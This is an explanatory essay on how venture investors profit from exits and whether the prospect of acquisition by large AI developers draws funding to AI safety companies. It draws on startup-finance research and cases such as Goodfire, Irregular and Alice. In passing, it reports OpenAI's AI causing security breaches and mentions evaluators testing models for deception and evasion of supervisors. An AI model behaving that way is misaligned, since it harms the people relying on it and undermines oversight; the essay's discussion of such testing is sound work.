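# Exit by acquisition and the funding of early-stage AI safety organisations

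## How startup investors are repaid and which AI safety organisations seek them

An exit is an event that lets investors in a startup turn their shares into money. Usually a larger firm buys the company; less often, the company lists its shares on a stock exchange. Venture capitalists, who invest in startups professionally, depend on exits because startups seldom pay dividends and their shares are hard to sell while the company is private.

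AI safety organisations study whether AI systems are dangerous and look for ways to make them less so. Some are charities funded by grants. Others are safety companies, which are for-profit firms whose main product is the evaluation, monitoring, interpretability or protection of AI systems. Their investors, like any others, want an exit. The large AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, train the most capable general-purpose models. They are among the richest possible buyers of safety companies, and their models are also the ones that need testing. Some people think the prospect of a sale attracts money that safety work could not get otherwise. Others think a sale to a developer damages the product or the market for it, and a third group would fund evaluation without relying on a sale. All three positions depend on how venture investors earn their returns.

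### Why a fund needs a few large exits

A venture fund is a partnership with a fixed life, typically ten years with optional extensions of a year or two, according to the trade association of American venture investors (NVCA, 2026). Pension funds, university endowments and wealthy families put up most of the money and take no part in daily decisions. The venture firm picks the companies, and typically charges 2% of the committed money each year and keeps 20% of the profit above an agreed minimum return.

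Those charges raise the return a fund needs from its investments. A $100 million fund that pays the 2% fee for ten years has $80 million left to invest. To double its backers' money, the fund must turn that $80 million into $225 million, or 2.8 times as much (leaving aside the agreed minimum return), because the venture firm keeps a fifth of the $125 million profit.

Most of the companies will contribute little or nothing to that total. *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) compared what investors put in and got back from US startups that raised a first early-stage venture round between 1985 and 2009. About 55% ended at a loss, while the 6% that returned more than five times the investment produced about half of all the money that came back. Many exit prices were missing, so the paper used assumed values (1.5 times cost for an acquisition with no reported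 price, for instance), but the pattern held under a wide range of other assumptions.

Even skilled investors cannot reliably avoid the failures. Kerr and colleagues also obtained the scores that partners at one large and successful venture firm gave companies when they first invested, and found a correlation of only 0.1 between score and eventual return. Sequoia Capital and Kleiner Perkins each put $12.5 million into Google in 1999, when the search market already looked crowded, and by the time Sequoia sold in 2005 its stake was worth more than $4 billion. Bessemer, another respected firm, had passed on the deal. Exit value can be extremely concentrated even across the whole American market. In the first quarter of 2026, the exits of the AI developer xAI and the cloud-security firm Wiz made up 81.2% of all venture exit value, according to the *Q1 2026 PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026).

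Since nobody can pick the winners in advance, funds invest in small steps to learn which projects are promising. Kerr and colleagues give a simplified example. A project costs $110 and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000, so on average it loses $10 and nobody should fund it. Suppose a test gives a good result one time in ten, and a good result raises the project's chance of success to 10%. After a good result the project is worth $890 on average, so the test is worth buying at any price under $89. Early venture rounds work like that test, and the method favours businesses that can show quickly and cheaply whether they will work. Venture firms largely gave up on companies producing renewable energy after learning that these companies had to build a full-scale plant before anyone knew whether the business would work.

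Time is also a constraint, because venture funds have ten-year terms. The median venture-backed company that listed in the United States in 2025 did so 7.85 years after its first venture funding, a record in NVCA's figures. A fund that provided that first funding in its own third year would reach the end of its term at about the time the company listed. Extensions were meant to be exceptions but have become routine, and one institutional investor reported holding stakes in funds 15 to 20 years old.

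*What Happens When Unicorns Exist, But Don't Exit* (Siegel Singh, 2026) explains that venture-backed companies typically favour acquisitions over stock market listings because acquisitions pay out sooner and depend less on market conditions. NVCA counted 1,463 exits in 2025, of which 1,396 were acquisitions and 49 were listings. These numbers overstate the financial importance of acquisitions, though. Fewer than one in seven buyers disclosed a price, and NVCA suspects that most of the undisclosed deals were distressed sales or purchases made for the staff. The 49 listings produced $105.2 billion, nearly as much as all the acquisitions with a known price.

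Stock market listings remained scarce in 2026. Only 18 companies went public in the third quarter, while 992 private companies worth at least $1 billion were still waiting, according to the *PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026). Investors can also sell their shares to other investors, and they sold about $106 billion of them that way in 2025, but NVCA reports that 20 startups accounted for 86.4% of the trading. The realistic exit for a small company with a specialised product is to be bought by a bigger firm.

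### A worked example

Suppose a fund pays $4 million for 20% of a new company. The price values the company at $20 million including the new money and $16 million before it, which happens to be the 2025 median for an American seed round, the first substantial round of outside investment, in NVCA's data. Ignore dilution, the shrinking of the fund's percentage as later investors buy new shares. The fund sees three possible futures:

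| Outcome | Chance | Value of the company | Value of the fund's 20% | Chance × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 60% | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Sale to a larger firm | 30% | $100 million | $20 million | $6 million |
| Lasting independent company | 10% | $400 million | $80 million | $8 million |
| Total | 100% | | | $14 million |

The expected return is $14 million, or 3.5 times the stake. The fund invests if it requires a return of 3 times its stake, or about 20% a year over six years.

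If the company could not be sold, the middle row would drop to zero. The expected return would then be $8 million, which is twice the stake or about 12% a year, and the fund would not invest, even though the company's chance of lasting success would be the same. The decision therefore depends on the outcome in which the company does moderately well and somebody buys it.

On the same figures, the fund needs at least a 20% chance of a sale at $100 million, or a price of at least about $67 million if the chance of a sale is 30%.

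Two simplifications skew this example in opposite directions. Valuing a moderately successful company at zero if it has no buyer is harsh, because it might still pay dividends or grow slowly into something the fund could sell after its tenth year. The example may also overstate the return from the $400 million company, since investors still need a way to turn their shares into cash. The median venture-backed company that listed in 2025 was worth $1.05 billion before counting the money raised in the listing, so a listing at $400 million would be small by current standards.

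### Who receives the money in each kind of deal

In an ordinary sale, the buyer pays for the company's shares, and founders, employees and investors each receive part of the price in proportion to the shares they hold. Hutchinson (2026), in *The Rise of the Pracquisition*, uses this equal treatment as the baseline against which newer deals look odd. But venture investors usually hold preferred stock, which normally carries a liquidation preference, the right to get their money back from a sale before founders and employees receive anything.

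If a company has raised $20 million from investors and sells for $15 million, the investors are owed $20 million first, so they take all $15 million and the founders get nothing. If founders and staff held 60% of the shares, a proportional split would have given them $9 million. Holloway's *Definition of liquidation preference* explains that employees' equity is likewise worthless unless the price exceeds what the investors are owed. Staff can therefore receive nothing for years of stock options even when their company announces a sale in the millions.

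The standard preference stops mattering at higher prices. Startup Company Lawyer (2007) explains that an investor with "non-participating" preferred stock usually either takes back the original investment or converts to common shares and takes a proportional part of the price, whichever is more. In the worked example, the fund takes back its $4 million, or whatever is available if that is less, when the price is below $20 million. Above $20 million, its 20% share is worth more, so at a price of $100 million it converts and collects $20 million. "Participating" stock is more favourable to investors because they get their money back and then also share in the remainder.

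Investors can also negotiate a liquidation preference worth a multiple of their investment. WilmerHale's *How liquidation preferences work* gives payouts for investors who put in $4 million for half of a company with a preference of twice their money. If the company sells for $5 million, they take all of it. At $10 million, they take $8 million and the common shareholders get $2 million. At $20 million, they convert to common shares and each side gets $10 million. Hutchinson describes a preference of one times the investment as standard and anything higher as unusual.

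A stock market listing lets investors and employees sell their shares at the market price, but does not itself pay them. According to NVCA, two-thirds of the companies valued above $1 billion that listed in 2025 did so below their last private valuation.

An acqui-hire is a purchase made mainly to employ a company's staff, after which the buyer often closes the product. Hutchinson, drawing on earlier work by the legal scholars John Coyle and Gregg Polsky, cites social norms and tax as the reasons the staff don't just resign and join the buyer. Selling a startup carried more prestige in Silicon Valley than quitting one, founders wanted their investors to feel fairly treated, and money that engineers received for their shares counted as capital gains instead of salary. Shareholders who did not join the buyer could also be paid, but the amount depends on the price, and in a small acqui-hire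 the liquidation preference may leave common shareholders with nothing.

In a licence-and-hire deal, a large firm licenses a startup's technology and hires its leaders without buying the company. Hutchinson calls this a "pracquisition" and Siegel Singh calls it a "reverse-acquihire". Because control of the company does not change hands, the deal avoids the notice and waiting period that American antitrust law imposes on large mergers. Founders and sought-after engineers are rewarded through new employment contracts. Investors depend on the licence fee, which the startup can pass on to shareholders as a dividend. Walker (2025), in *Did Windsurf Employees Get Screwed by the Google Deal*, describes this for Google's $2.4 billion licence from Windsurf, a maker of AI coding tools. Hutchinson argues that the fee also buys off investors who might otherwise sue the founders for abandoning them.

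Investors' returns from these deals vary, and the reported figures require caution. Microsoft paid about $650 million in its 2024 deal with the AI developer Inflection: $620 million for the licence and $30 million for a waiver of legal claims over the hiring. Hutchinson cites an analysis by Kenn So in which Inflection's earlier investors receive 1.5 times their $225 million and its later ones 1.1 times their $1.3 billion. Those payments would total almost $1.8 billion, so Microsoft's money alone cannot have covered them. Investors in Adept, another AI startup, had put in $414 million and got back only that amount when Amazon licensed its models and hired its founders. If the $100 million sale in the worked example likewise only returned investors' money, the fund's expected return would fall from 3.5 times to 2.3 times, too low for it to invest.

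### What each kind of safety organisation has to sell

Evaluators test AI models or products for dangerous abilities, unsafe behaviour or security flaws. Some of the best known are non-profits, such as METR, which measures what AI systems can do on their own and relies on donations. Developers, governments and the public use a non-profit evaluator's results, and they need not pay for them. A non-profit has no shares, so a venture fund cannot buy a stake in it or be repaid through its sale. A developer can still hire away the staff, but there are no shareholders to claim a payment.

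An evaluator can also be a company or become one. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, has made that change. If such a company focuses on the most capable models, its natural customers are governments and the few developers that train those models. Its owners can legally sell it because it has shares, but finding a buyer that isn't one of its customers is harder.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Any safety company can adopt this legal form, although PBCs are often treated as a separate group. A PBC can issue preferred stock, raise venture money and accept a takeover offer. Its stated purpose gives directors a reason to turn down a buyer who would drop the safety work, but does not forbid the sale.

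Among AI safety organisations, firms that sell testing and security tools to businesses most resemble ordinary startups. Their customers are companies that put AI into their products, such as a bank whose chatbot can look up accounts. The tools attack the product to find its failures before others do (red teaming), or block malicious inputs and monitor for leaks of private data once the product is running. Cybersecurity vendors and cloud providers can add these tools to what they already sell, so the firms have several kinds of potential buyer. Established technology companies have bought a number of these firms since 2024.

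Interpretability firms try to work out what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Goodfire, a San Francisco public benefit corporation, sells a platform that customers use to examine models, change their behaviour and monitor them in use. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* reports that the company raised $50 million less than a year after its founding, in a round led by Menlo Ventures that included Anthropic. Goodfire's shareholders can sell it like any other company, and one of them, Anthropic, is a large AI developer with an obvious interest in the technology. Goodfire describes interpretability as the toolset for a new domain of science, an investment that takes longer to pay off than a security filter and is therefore less suited to a ten-year fund.

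Security for business customers and the evaluation of catastrophic risk share some methods, especially red teaming, and one firm may do both, but they have little in common as businesses. A bank bears the loss if its chatbot leaks account details, so it has its own reason to pay for security, as do thousands of other firms. An evaluator of catastrophic risk tests whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or would evade the people supervising it. Most of that harm would fall on people who bought nothing from the developer or the evaluator. The evaluator's customer is the developer, whose permission it needs to test a model thoroughly before release and whose product could be delayed by a bad result.

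A run of lucrative sales among security firms would therefore be good evidence that other security firms could sell for high prices, but much weaker evidence that catastrophic-risk evaluators could. The fund in the worked example needed at least a 20% chance of a $100 million sale, which a security firm with a dozen plausible acquirers might offer. If an evaluator's only plausible acquirers are the handful of developers it tests, an investor would have to assume that one of them wants to buy it and that its directors would agree to sell.

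## The case that the prospect of a sale brings private money into AI safety

People who want more AI safety startups mainly argue that an organisation that can offer a return has far more potential funders. Few charitable funders pay for AI safety, while a great many venture funds want to invest in AI. Advocates have written much less about how investors would collect that return, and very little about selling the organisation to a large AI developer.

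### Startups as a way to raise more money

*There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups*, a forum post by vaniver and co-authors from AE Studio (2024), was an early statement of this view. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend. AE Studio is a consultancy that also does alignment research, and it hoped to launch startups itself. The writers expected more money to be available for investments than for donations in the short term. They also expected successful companies to later produce founders and employees with enough money and technical knowledge to fund the next round of projects.

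The co-authors also argued that some alignment research may be too expensive and uncertain for existing organisations to attempt. They pointed to OpenAI, which they said never gave its safety team the resources it had promised. They argued that investors who expect a very large reward from the rare success have a reason to fund such experiments. The co-authors wrote that "most will fail, but the ones that succeed will be hugely impactful", which is how venture investors think about their companies. They expected reliable and aligned systems to be most in demand, so that solving part of the problem would be profitable. They did not discuss who would buy the companies.

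In 2026 two organisers of an incubator programme for AI safety founders, one of whom was also building a safety company, compared venture funding with grants. They cited an estimate that venture funds invested about $190 billion in AI in 2025, and noted that Flapping Airplanes, a new AI lab, raised $180 million in one round, about what some of the largest AI safety grantmakers give away in a year. A charity depends on a handful of funders and can be in trouble if one loses interest, whereas a company with a good business case can approach many investors. A company can also pay early employees partly in shares, which a charity can't. If the company does well, its founders, staff and investors can put their gains into more safety work.

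The $190 billion is more than safety companies could raise, because it covers all of AI and investors will move money into safety only if they expect a competitive return. The organisers accept this, and describe the claim that safety products will sell as a hypothesis for founders to test.

Geoff Ralston makes the case from an investor's point of view in *How profits can drive AI safety*. Ralston was president of the startup accelerator Y Combinator and now runs the Safe AI Fund, which invests in young companies working on AI safety and security. He thinks safety makes people trust a technology enough to use it, as it did with air travel. He compares AI safety most closely to cybersecurity, which he describes as a $300 billion industry that makes online business possible. The fund's companies include one that verifies where an AI computation takes place, one that develops insurance standards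 for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and one that defends small businesses against digital attacks. He writes that investors who back such companies "are chasing returns".

The customers in Ralston's examples have their own reasons to pay, so his case for profit is stronger for security products than for tests of catastrophic risk.

### Which benefits depend on a sale

A safety company could provide two of the benefits without an exit, by living on its customers' payments indefinitely. The incubator's organisers value revenue as a reality check, because customers stop paying for things they don't want. They also think products spread safety work more widely than research papers do. They compare this to fraud prevention, where a shop's card terminal, the payment processor, the card network and the bank can each stop a bad payment. A request to an AI application likewise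 passes through several firms' systems.

The financial benefits are different, because investors, staff and founders can usually spend their gains only after an exit. The arguments about capital, staff and reinvestment therefore assume exits, though the people making them hardly mention any. A stock market listing would work just as well as an acquisition.

A commenter on the 2024 post argued, based on a forecast of AI progress, that alignment startups should aim mainly to be bought. The commenter worked at an AI startup, had worked at a fair number of others in Silicon Valley, and wanted to join an alignment startup if someone founded one. Founders and their investors could make a lot of money, the commenter wrote, through a successful listing or a successful sale to a large company, even one buying partly to hire the staff. The commenter thought superintelligence (AI far more capable than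 people) might be only three to five years away, and expected alignment to change greatly once systems passed human level. Rich developers might then be "desperately looking for" alignment technology and people with experience.

The short timeline matters because, at the eight-year pace typical of recent American listings, a startup that raised its first money when the 2024 post appeared would list in 2032, well after the period in which the commenter expected developers to be desperate. Someone replied that the average wait for a listing might also shrink if AI progressed fast enough.

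This forecast would bring in money today only if developers bought whole companies at prices that reward investors, and if investors believed the forecast early enough to act on it. Developers might instead hire the people they want, or license the technology and hire staff in a deal that only returns investors' money, as Amazon did with Adept. The commenter argued that developers would need the work, but did not establish what they would pay or whether investors would believe the forecast.

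The commenter also acknowledged that a company hoping to sell its technology has a reason not to publish everything its researchers discover. The commenter thought founders could cope with this, since startups already build businesses around software they give away.

### What investors say about exits

Direct evidence would come from investors explaining how they expected to sell their shares in a safety company. Ralston asks whether safety companies can become "profitable, enduring businesses" and answers that they must, but he does not mention selling them.

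Other investors have talked about customers or technology. Deedy Das of Menlo Ventures, which led Goodfire's $50 million round in 2025, said the firm's team would "help enterprises truly understand, guide, and control their AI systems". In Goodfire's announcement of the round, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called interpretability one of the best bets for making AI models understandable and steerable. Anthropic does interpretability research itself and would like to see it succeed. Amodei's statement is compatible with wanting to buy Goodfire one day but doesn't imply it.

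Security investors sound much like Das. Rein Security, which protects businesses' AI agents while they run, raised $25 million in October 2026. In The Paypers' *Rein Security secures USD 25 mln Series A*, one backer called agent security a fast-moving and underserved area and another said existing frameworks could not handle agents working in live systems, but neither mentioned a buyer for the company.

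This silence is weak evidence that investors aren't thinking about a sale. Funding announcements are partly advertising, and a startup trying to sign up a bank would not want its investors to predict that another firm will soon own it. Surveys asking investors in safety companies how much a possible sale affects their decisions are hard to find, if any exist. The claim that sales attract money to AI safety therefore rests largely on inference, which is the biggest gap in the case for it.

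### What the large funding rounds suggest

Investors have put large sums into some safety companies. In *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, Goodfire announced a further $150 million in funding at a valuation of $1.25 billion.

Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, tests how people might use AI models for cyberattacks or fraud. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all hired it, according to The Information's *Why It Pays to Hack OpenAI and Anthropic Models*. Irregular had already raised $80 million when Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* (2026) reported in September that it was seeking more.

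Alice, formerly ActiveFence, attacks AI models before release to find weaknesses, and also sells testing to businesses that use AI. It raised $140 million in August 2026. Alice's chief executive told Bloomberg the company was worth close to $1 billion, while the Israeli newspaper Calcalist reported a value of $700 million to $800 million (Dina 2026, *Alice raises $140mn to stress-test the models Anthropic and Google ship*).

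These valuations give a rough idea of the exits investors need. If an investor wants 20% a year and expects to wait three years, the company's value at exit must average 1.73 times its value today across all possible outcomes, ignoring dilution by later investors.

| Company | Latest round | Reported valuation | Average value needed in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire | $150 million, February 2026 | $1.25 billion | $2.2 billion |
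| Irregular | Not final in September 2026 | $1.5 billion | $2.6 billion |
| Alice | $140 million, August 2026 | $0.7–1.0 billion | $1.2–1.7 billion |

Investors don't pay these prices in the hope of a small acqui-hire, but the prices don't show whether they expect a large sale or a large independent company. Goodfire's valuation would make equal sense to an investor who saw a 43% chance of a $5 billion sale and to one who saw an 11% chance of an independent company worth $20 billion, if both expected nothing otherwise.

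A possible sale can also matter to investors who expect a company to stay independent, because it limits their losses. Goodfire's two large rounds raised $200 million. If those investors hold the standard liquidation preference, a sale at $300 million would probably return all their money, even though the company would have lost three-quarters of its February value. That protection lets investors pay more for shares or back a riskier research plan. This may be the most plausible way a possible sale affects large rounds, and investors would have little reason to mention it in an announcement.

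#### Goodfire's talks with OpenAI

Goodfire is also the best test of the 2024 comment. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI was trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. Sam Altman, its chief executive, and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that a senior OpenAI manager suggested buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion or finding another way to work together commercially. The two sides did not agree on a purchase, and in November OpenAI announced that Goodfire would be one of several outside evaluators, with its researchers working inside OpenAI.

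At $5 billion, the shares that investors bought for $150 million in February would have been worth about $600 million, four times as much in less than a year, assuming that the $1.25 billion valuation included their money. The reported talks fit the 2024 comment well. About two years after the post, a rich developer with an urgent safety problem considered paying billions for a company that might help. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher at Goodfire, so the attraction may have been partly the staff, as the commenter also predicted.

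But Goodfire did not sell, because its managers thought the company could be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and had several developers as customers, according to a report relayed by IT之家. The talks also came after the February round, so they cannot explain why investors joined it, although some may have guessed that a developer would try to buy the company. The talks would most clearly affect the next interpretability startup, whose founders can now tell investors that OpenAI considered paying $5 billion for a company like theirs.

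Anthropic's part in the 2025 round is weaker evidence than it looks. IT之家 reports that Anthropic put in $1 million, its first direct investment in another startup. That was only 2% of the round, though Anthropic's name may have reassured other investors.

Goodfire seems to be planning a broad independent business. It works with Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation, and it has used interpretability to find a new class of possible markers for Alzheimer's disease in a biological model. Investors who believe in that plan are betting on medicine and science as much as on AI safety. The announcement also discusses making powerful AI safe at length, and some of the investors may share that aim, but the promise of returns in several industries would attract investors who don't.

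#### Irregular and Alice

Irregular is closer to the evaluators that matter most to the argument. Globes names Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google as customers, and these firms are also obvious candidates to buy it. If the market values Irregular in three years at ten times its yearly sales, a ratio chosen only for illustration, it would need sales of about $260 million to justify its price without being bought. That is $65 million from each of the four if it had no other customers. The largest developers could afford that, but it's a lot to pay for outside testing. Investors must expect very large contracts, many new customers or a purchase, and the reported valuation is consistent with any of these.

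Alice has more ways to succeed. It spent eight years cataloguing harmful material online before raising this round, so investors were buying into an established firm with business customers. Apax Digital Funds led the round and took a seat on the board. Bloomberg and Israeli outlets also named Samsung and the listed cybersecurity company SentinelOne as investors, but Dina notes that Alice's announcement did not. SentinelOne sells to the same kinds of customers and would be a natural buyer. However, companies also invest in startups to learn about a market or arrange a partnership, so SentinelOne's reported investment doesn't show that it plans to buy Alice.

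Firms that protect AI systems at ordinary businesses have also raised large sums. *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the Austin firm will use the money to expand its protection of AI systems in use, including AI agents that write software. The research firm Gartner, cited by The Paypers, expects spending on securing AI to reach nearly $4.8 billion in 2027 and $7.7 billion in 2028. A market growing by 60% a year gives investors a reason to buy shares even if they expect no acquisition. It also makes acquisitions more likely, because larger security firms want part of that market.

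Researchers cannot separate these motives by looking at funding rounds alone. They would need to compare similar companies with and without a realistic chance of being bought, as economists have tried to do for startups in other industries.

### Whether investors and customers distort the research

More money helps AI safety only if it pays for useful work. Investors need their money back within a fund's lifetime, and customers pay for what they want now, so critics worry that companies will drift towards research that sells. The forum post *consider starting a for profit company instead* shares that worry despite its title. Its author talked to many people and concluded that once a company is big enough to matter, its investors will quite likely press it to make money in ways that ruin the good it was doing, and that this is especially likely if the founders plan to do some of their good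 by donating the money from an exit.

An alignment method could satisfy today's customers and then fail on more capable models. The 2024 paper calls this a serious worry but argues that improving on today's methods is still worthwhile, that researchers can probably detect when a method stops working, and that repeated revision may turn a weak idea into one that lasts. Detecting failure depends on somebody continuing to test the method after customers have bought it, and a startup has little commercial reason to look for the point where its own product fails.

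Judd Rosenblatt, AE Studio's chief executive and a co-author of the post, conceded in the comments that safety startups might end up optimising for whatever appeals to investors. He also thought venture capitalists don't plan far enough ahead, even for their own profit, and hoped that investors who care about AI safety would be more patient. Some surely are, but a fund manager who cares about safety still has to repay the fund's backers on time, so patience depends on the fund's terms as well as the manager.

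The incubator's organisers reply that grants distort research too. Researchers chase publications at prestigious conferences and try to please grantmakers, and a charity can work on the wrong problem for years because nobody has to buy the results. A startup in the same position runs out of money, which at least shows that something went wrong. On this view, a company that abandons its original plan may have learned that the plan was bad.

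This criticism of grants is fair, but revenue corrects only the mistakes that customers notice. A bank will probably notice if its security filter misses attacks, but a developer may be satisfied with an evaluation that misses a dangerous ability. Ralston himself names existential threats from misaligned AI among the dangers "unlikely to yield to purely profit-driven solutions" and calls for public investment in alignment research.

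There is a similar disagreement about secrecy. The organisers accept that companies may keep their discoveries secret, but say that otherwise the discoveries would often not be made. They point out that this holds only if startups add people and money to the field instead of drawing staff away from non-profits. Goodfire appears to have done some of both. Its chief scientist came from Google DeepMind, while other team members left non-profits they had founded or put academic careers on hold.

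## What research on other startups shows about buyouts and early investment

Economists have two opposing theories about how buyouts affect startup funding. In one, more people found and fund startups because an established firm may pay well to acquire them. In the other, customers who expect a startup to be acquired early hold off on adopting its product, so the startup sells for a low price or never finds investors. Researchers have tested these theories mainly on software and internet companies, with conflicting results. None of the studies below covers AI safety companies.

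### Entry for buyout

*Entry for Buyout* (Rasmusen, 1988) showed that the possibility of a buyout can make entering a market profitable when it otherwise would not be. Suppose a monopolist earns $100 million. If a rival enters, competition pushes prices down and each firm earns $30 million. Entry costs $40 million, so a rival that expected to stay independent would lose $10 million and so would stay out.

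If the monopolist buys the newcomer, it earns $100 million again, whereas the two firms would earn $60 million between them as competitors. The purchase is therefore worth $40 million to them jointly. If they split that gain equally, the newcomer gets $50 million, which is the $30 million it could have earned by competing plus $20 million from the gain. That leaves it $10 million ahead after paying its entry cost. The monopolist keeps $50 million, which is more than the $30 million it would earn by competing.

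The result depends on bargaining. The newcomer needs a quarter of the $40 million to break even, and it should stay out if it would get less.

A monopolist can try to deter rivals with the standard tactic of building spare capacity, which threatens them with very low prices if they enter, but Rasmusen found that this can backfire. Suppose the spare capacity would cut the newcomer's profit from competing to $20 million and the monopolist's to $10 million. Avoiding that competition is now worth $70 million to the two firms together. If they split that gain equally, the newcomer gets $20 million plus $35 million, or $55 million, which is more than before.

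The newcomer in this example doesn't need a better product, because the monopolist pays it to stop competing. The prospect of a buyout can therefore attract investment without benefiting the public. Most safety companies don't compete with AI developers, so a developer would usually buy one for its technology or staff. The two sides would then bargain over the value these add to the buyer's business.

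The buyer's motive also determines whether having several possible buyers helps a startup. Rasmusen found that several established firms in a market can discourage startups from entering in order to be bought out. A likely reason is that the firm that buys the newcomer pays the whole purchase price while its competitors also benefit from the higher market prices, so each waits for another to act. Several potential entrants can discourage such entry too, since a firm that buys one newcomer may soon face the next. But if the buyers want the technology for their own use, they have to outbid each other.

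### How an expected sale can lower the price

A kill zone is a market area in which investors hold back because a dominant firm may copy or absorb newcomers. Kamepalli, Rajan and Zingales (2020), in *Kill Zone*, set out to explain why investors might avoid such an area even when the dominant firm pays high prices for startups. They imagine a new social network that is better than the established one. App designers must spend money to make their apps work on it, and customers must take the trouble to move. If the established platform buys the newcomer, it will build the better technology into its own service and everybody will get the improvement for nothing. The kill zone then develops in five steps:

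1. App designers expect an early purchase, so many of them don't adapt their apps.
2. Customers find few apps on the new network and stay where they are.
3. With few customers, the new network could earn little from advertising on its own.
4. It therefore has a weak position in takeover talks and accepts a low price.
5. Investors foresee the low price and don't fund the company.

In the original version of the paper, Kamepalli and colleagues put more weight on early customers, who wait for the new product to become part of the old one. The 2022 revision adds app designers, whose choices also show ordinary customers whether the new network is any good.

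A customer in the model moves only if

(quality gain − value of missing apps) × time until the merger > cost of moving.

Suppose the new network's quality is worth an extra $5 a month to each customer, but its missing apps cost them $3 a month. A customer who moves then gains $48 if the merger is two years away and $12 if it is six months away. If the cost of moving is spread evenly between $0 and $100 across customers, 48% of them move in the first case and 12% in the second. Even 12% is too high, because fewer designers will adapt their apps for such a small audience, leaving customers with more missing apps.

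The same effect can make it unprofitable to enter for a buyout in Rasmusen's example. Suppose customers' reluctance means that the newcomer would earn only $5 million on its own instead of $30 million, while the monopolist would still earn $90 million. A purchase would then raise the two firms' combined profit by only $5 million. The newcomer would get $7.5 million, far less than its $40 million entry cost. If everyone expects an immediate purchase, no customers switch to the startup and it is worth nothing, however good its technology.

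That extreme result depends on the assumption that advertisers pay for the number of users and don't care about quality, so a better product is worth money to the startup only if it attracts users. A company that charges for a security tool is in a different position, because an acquirer could charge for the tool too and might pay a good price before many customers had adopted it.

A founder can't easily solve the problem by promising never to sell because, as Kamepalli and colleagues point out, nobody should believe the promise if selling would earn more. Paying designers to adapt is also difficult, since the established platform can pay them more not to, and customers would no longer learn anything from the designers' choice.

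The effect would disappear if designers could adapt for free, or if the platforms worked together so well that users of one could reach everyone on the other. In the model, stricter merger rules reliably encourage entry only when the established firm has most of the bargaining power, for instance because it can copy the newcomer's technology. In most cases Kamepalli and colleagues would rather delay mergers than ban them, because a merger eventually brings the better technology to everyone.

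Motta and Shelegia, in *The Kill Zone*, describe another version, in which the platform eliminates the threat by copying the product without buying anything.

Safety companies mostly make products that work alongside AI models rather than replace them. Kamepalli and colleagues argue that their reasoning also applies to such products if the dominant firm already offers a weaker version. Their example is DoubleClick, which displayed and tracked advertisements across many websites before Google bought it. Advertisers who expected the purchase had a reason to keep using Google's inferior service until it happened. A company selling safeguards could struggle to win customers for the same reason if an AI developer gave away basic safeguards with its models.

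### Evidence that buyouts attract investment

*Venture Capital Investments, Merger Activity, and Competition Laws around the World* (Phillips and Zhdanov, 2024) provides the broadest support for entry for buyout. It covers 45 countries between 1985 and 2018 and finds that venture investment was higher after periods with more mergers and acquisitions, as one would expect if investors respond to better chances of selling.

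A promising new technology could also cause both the mergers and the investment, so changes in the law provide a better test. In an earlier version of the paper, *Venture Capital Investments and Merger and Acquisition Activity Around the World* (2017), Phillips and Zhdanov found that venture activity rose after countries passed laws making takeovers easier, and fell after American states passed laws making them harder. This is fairly good evidence that an active market for companies encourages investment in general, but we can infer little from it about a startup whose only likely buyer is a dominant firm.

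Eisfeld (2025), in *Entry and Acquisitions in Software Markets*, looked at business software, which is closer to what many AI security firms sell. She used the text of product descriptions to work out which products compete, and then estimated a model of founders' decisions to enter each market. In the model, an acquisition changes the competition that later startups face and also gives them hope of a buyout. The data covered 20,000 companies, according to HEC Lausanne's *Is it time to rethink Big Tech’s acquisition model?*

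Eisfeld then simulated the same markets under stricter rules. Banning all startup acquisitions reduced entry by about 16% in the average market, while blocking only high-priced purchases by established firms slightly raised it. An earlier version, Eisfeld (2024), estimated that a full ban would reduce entry by 8–20% in some markets.

No government has tried such a ban, so the 16% estimate depends on the accuracy of the model. It also counts lost companies without measuring how good they would have been. If the estimate is right, about five in six business software startups would still enter the market with acquisitions banned. The fund in the worked example refused to invest without a possible sale, but most founders and funds in this market may have good enough prospects without one.

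Jin, Leccese and Wagman (2025) measured investment directly by matching American startups that other firms bought between 2014 and 2016 with similar startups that were still independent in 2016. They used company descriptions to find other startups in the same line of business as each one, then compared how venture funding changed for those related to the purchased companies and those related to the independent ones. Purchases increased funding, especially in areas with few startups or with a lot of past acquisitions or venture investment. Purchases by the biggest technology platforms and by other large buyers had similar positive effects, but buyouts by private equity firms did not follow this pattern.

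Tiago Prado and Johannes Bauer also found an increase, but it was short-lived. They analysed 32,367 venture deals and 392 purchases by Google, Facebook, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft between 2010 and 2020. The American think tank ITIF reports in *Big Tech Acquisition of Tech Start-Ups Encourages Greater Venture Capital Activity* (2023) that investment rose significantly in the parts of the industry where one of the five had bought a startup, and that the study found no harm to funding. ITIF's title omits how long the increase lasted. The researchers' conference abstract, *Effects of Big Tech Acquisitions on Start-up Funding and Innovation* (2021), describes the effect as transient, with no lasting change in other companies' incentives to innovate.

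A short-lived increase can still matter to a founder who is raising money at the time. If a safety company sells for a high price in March, the founder of a similar company may find investors more willing in June, even if those investors lose interest two years later.

### Evidence of a kill zone

Venture capitalists disagree about whether kill zones exist. Kamepalli and colleagues quote Albert Wenger of Union Square Ventures, an early investor in Twitter, who called the kill zone "a real thing". Lexxion's *Venture capital and antitrust* quotes a managing director of Menlo Ventures, later an investor in Goodfire, who didn't think venture investors worried about competition from the big platforms.

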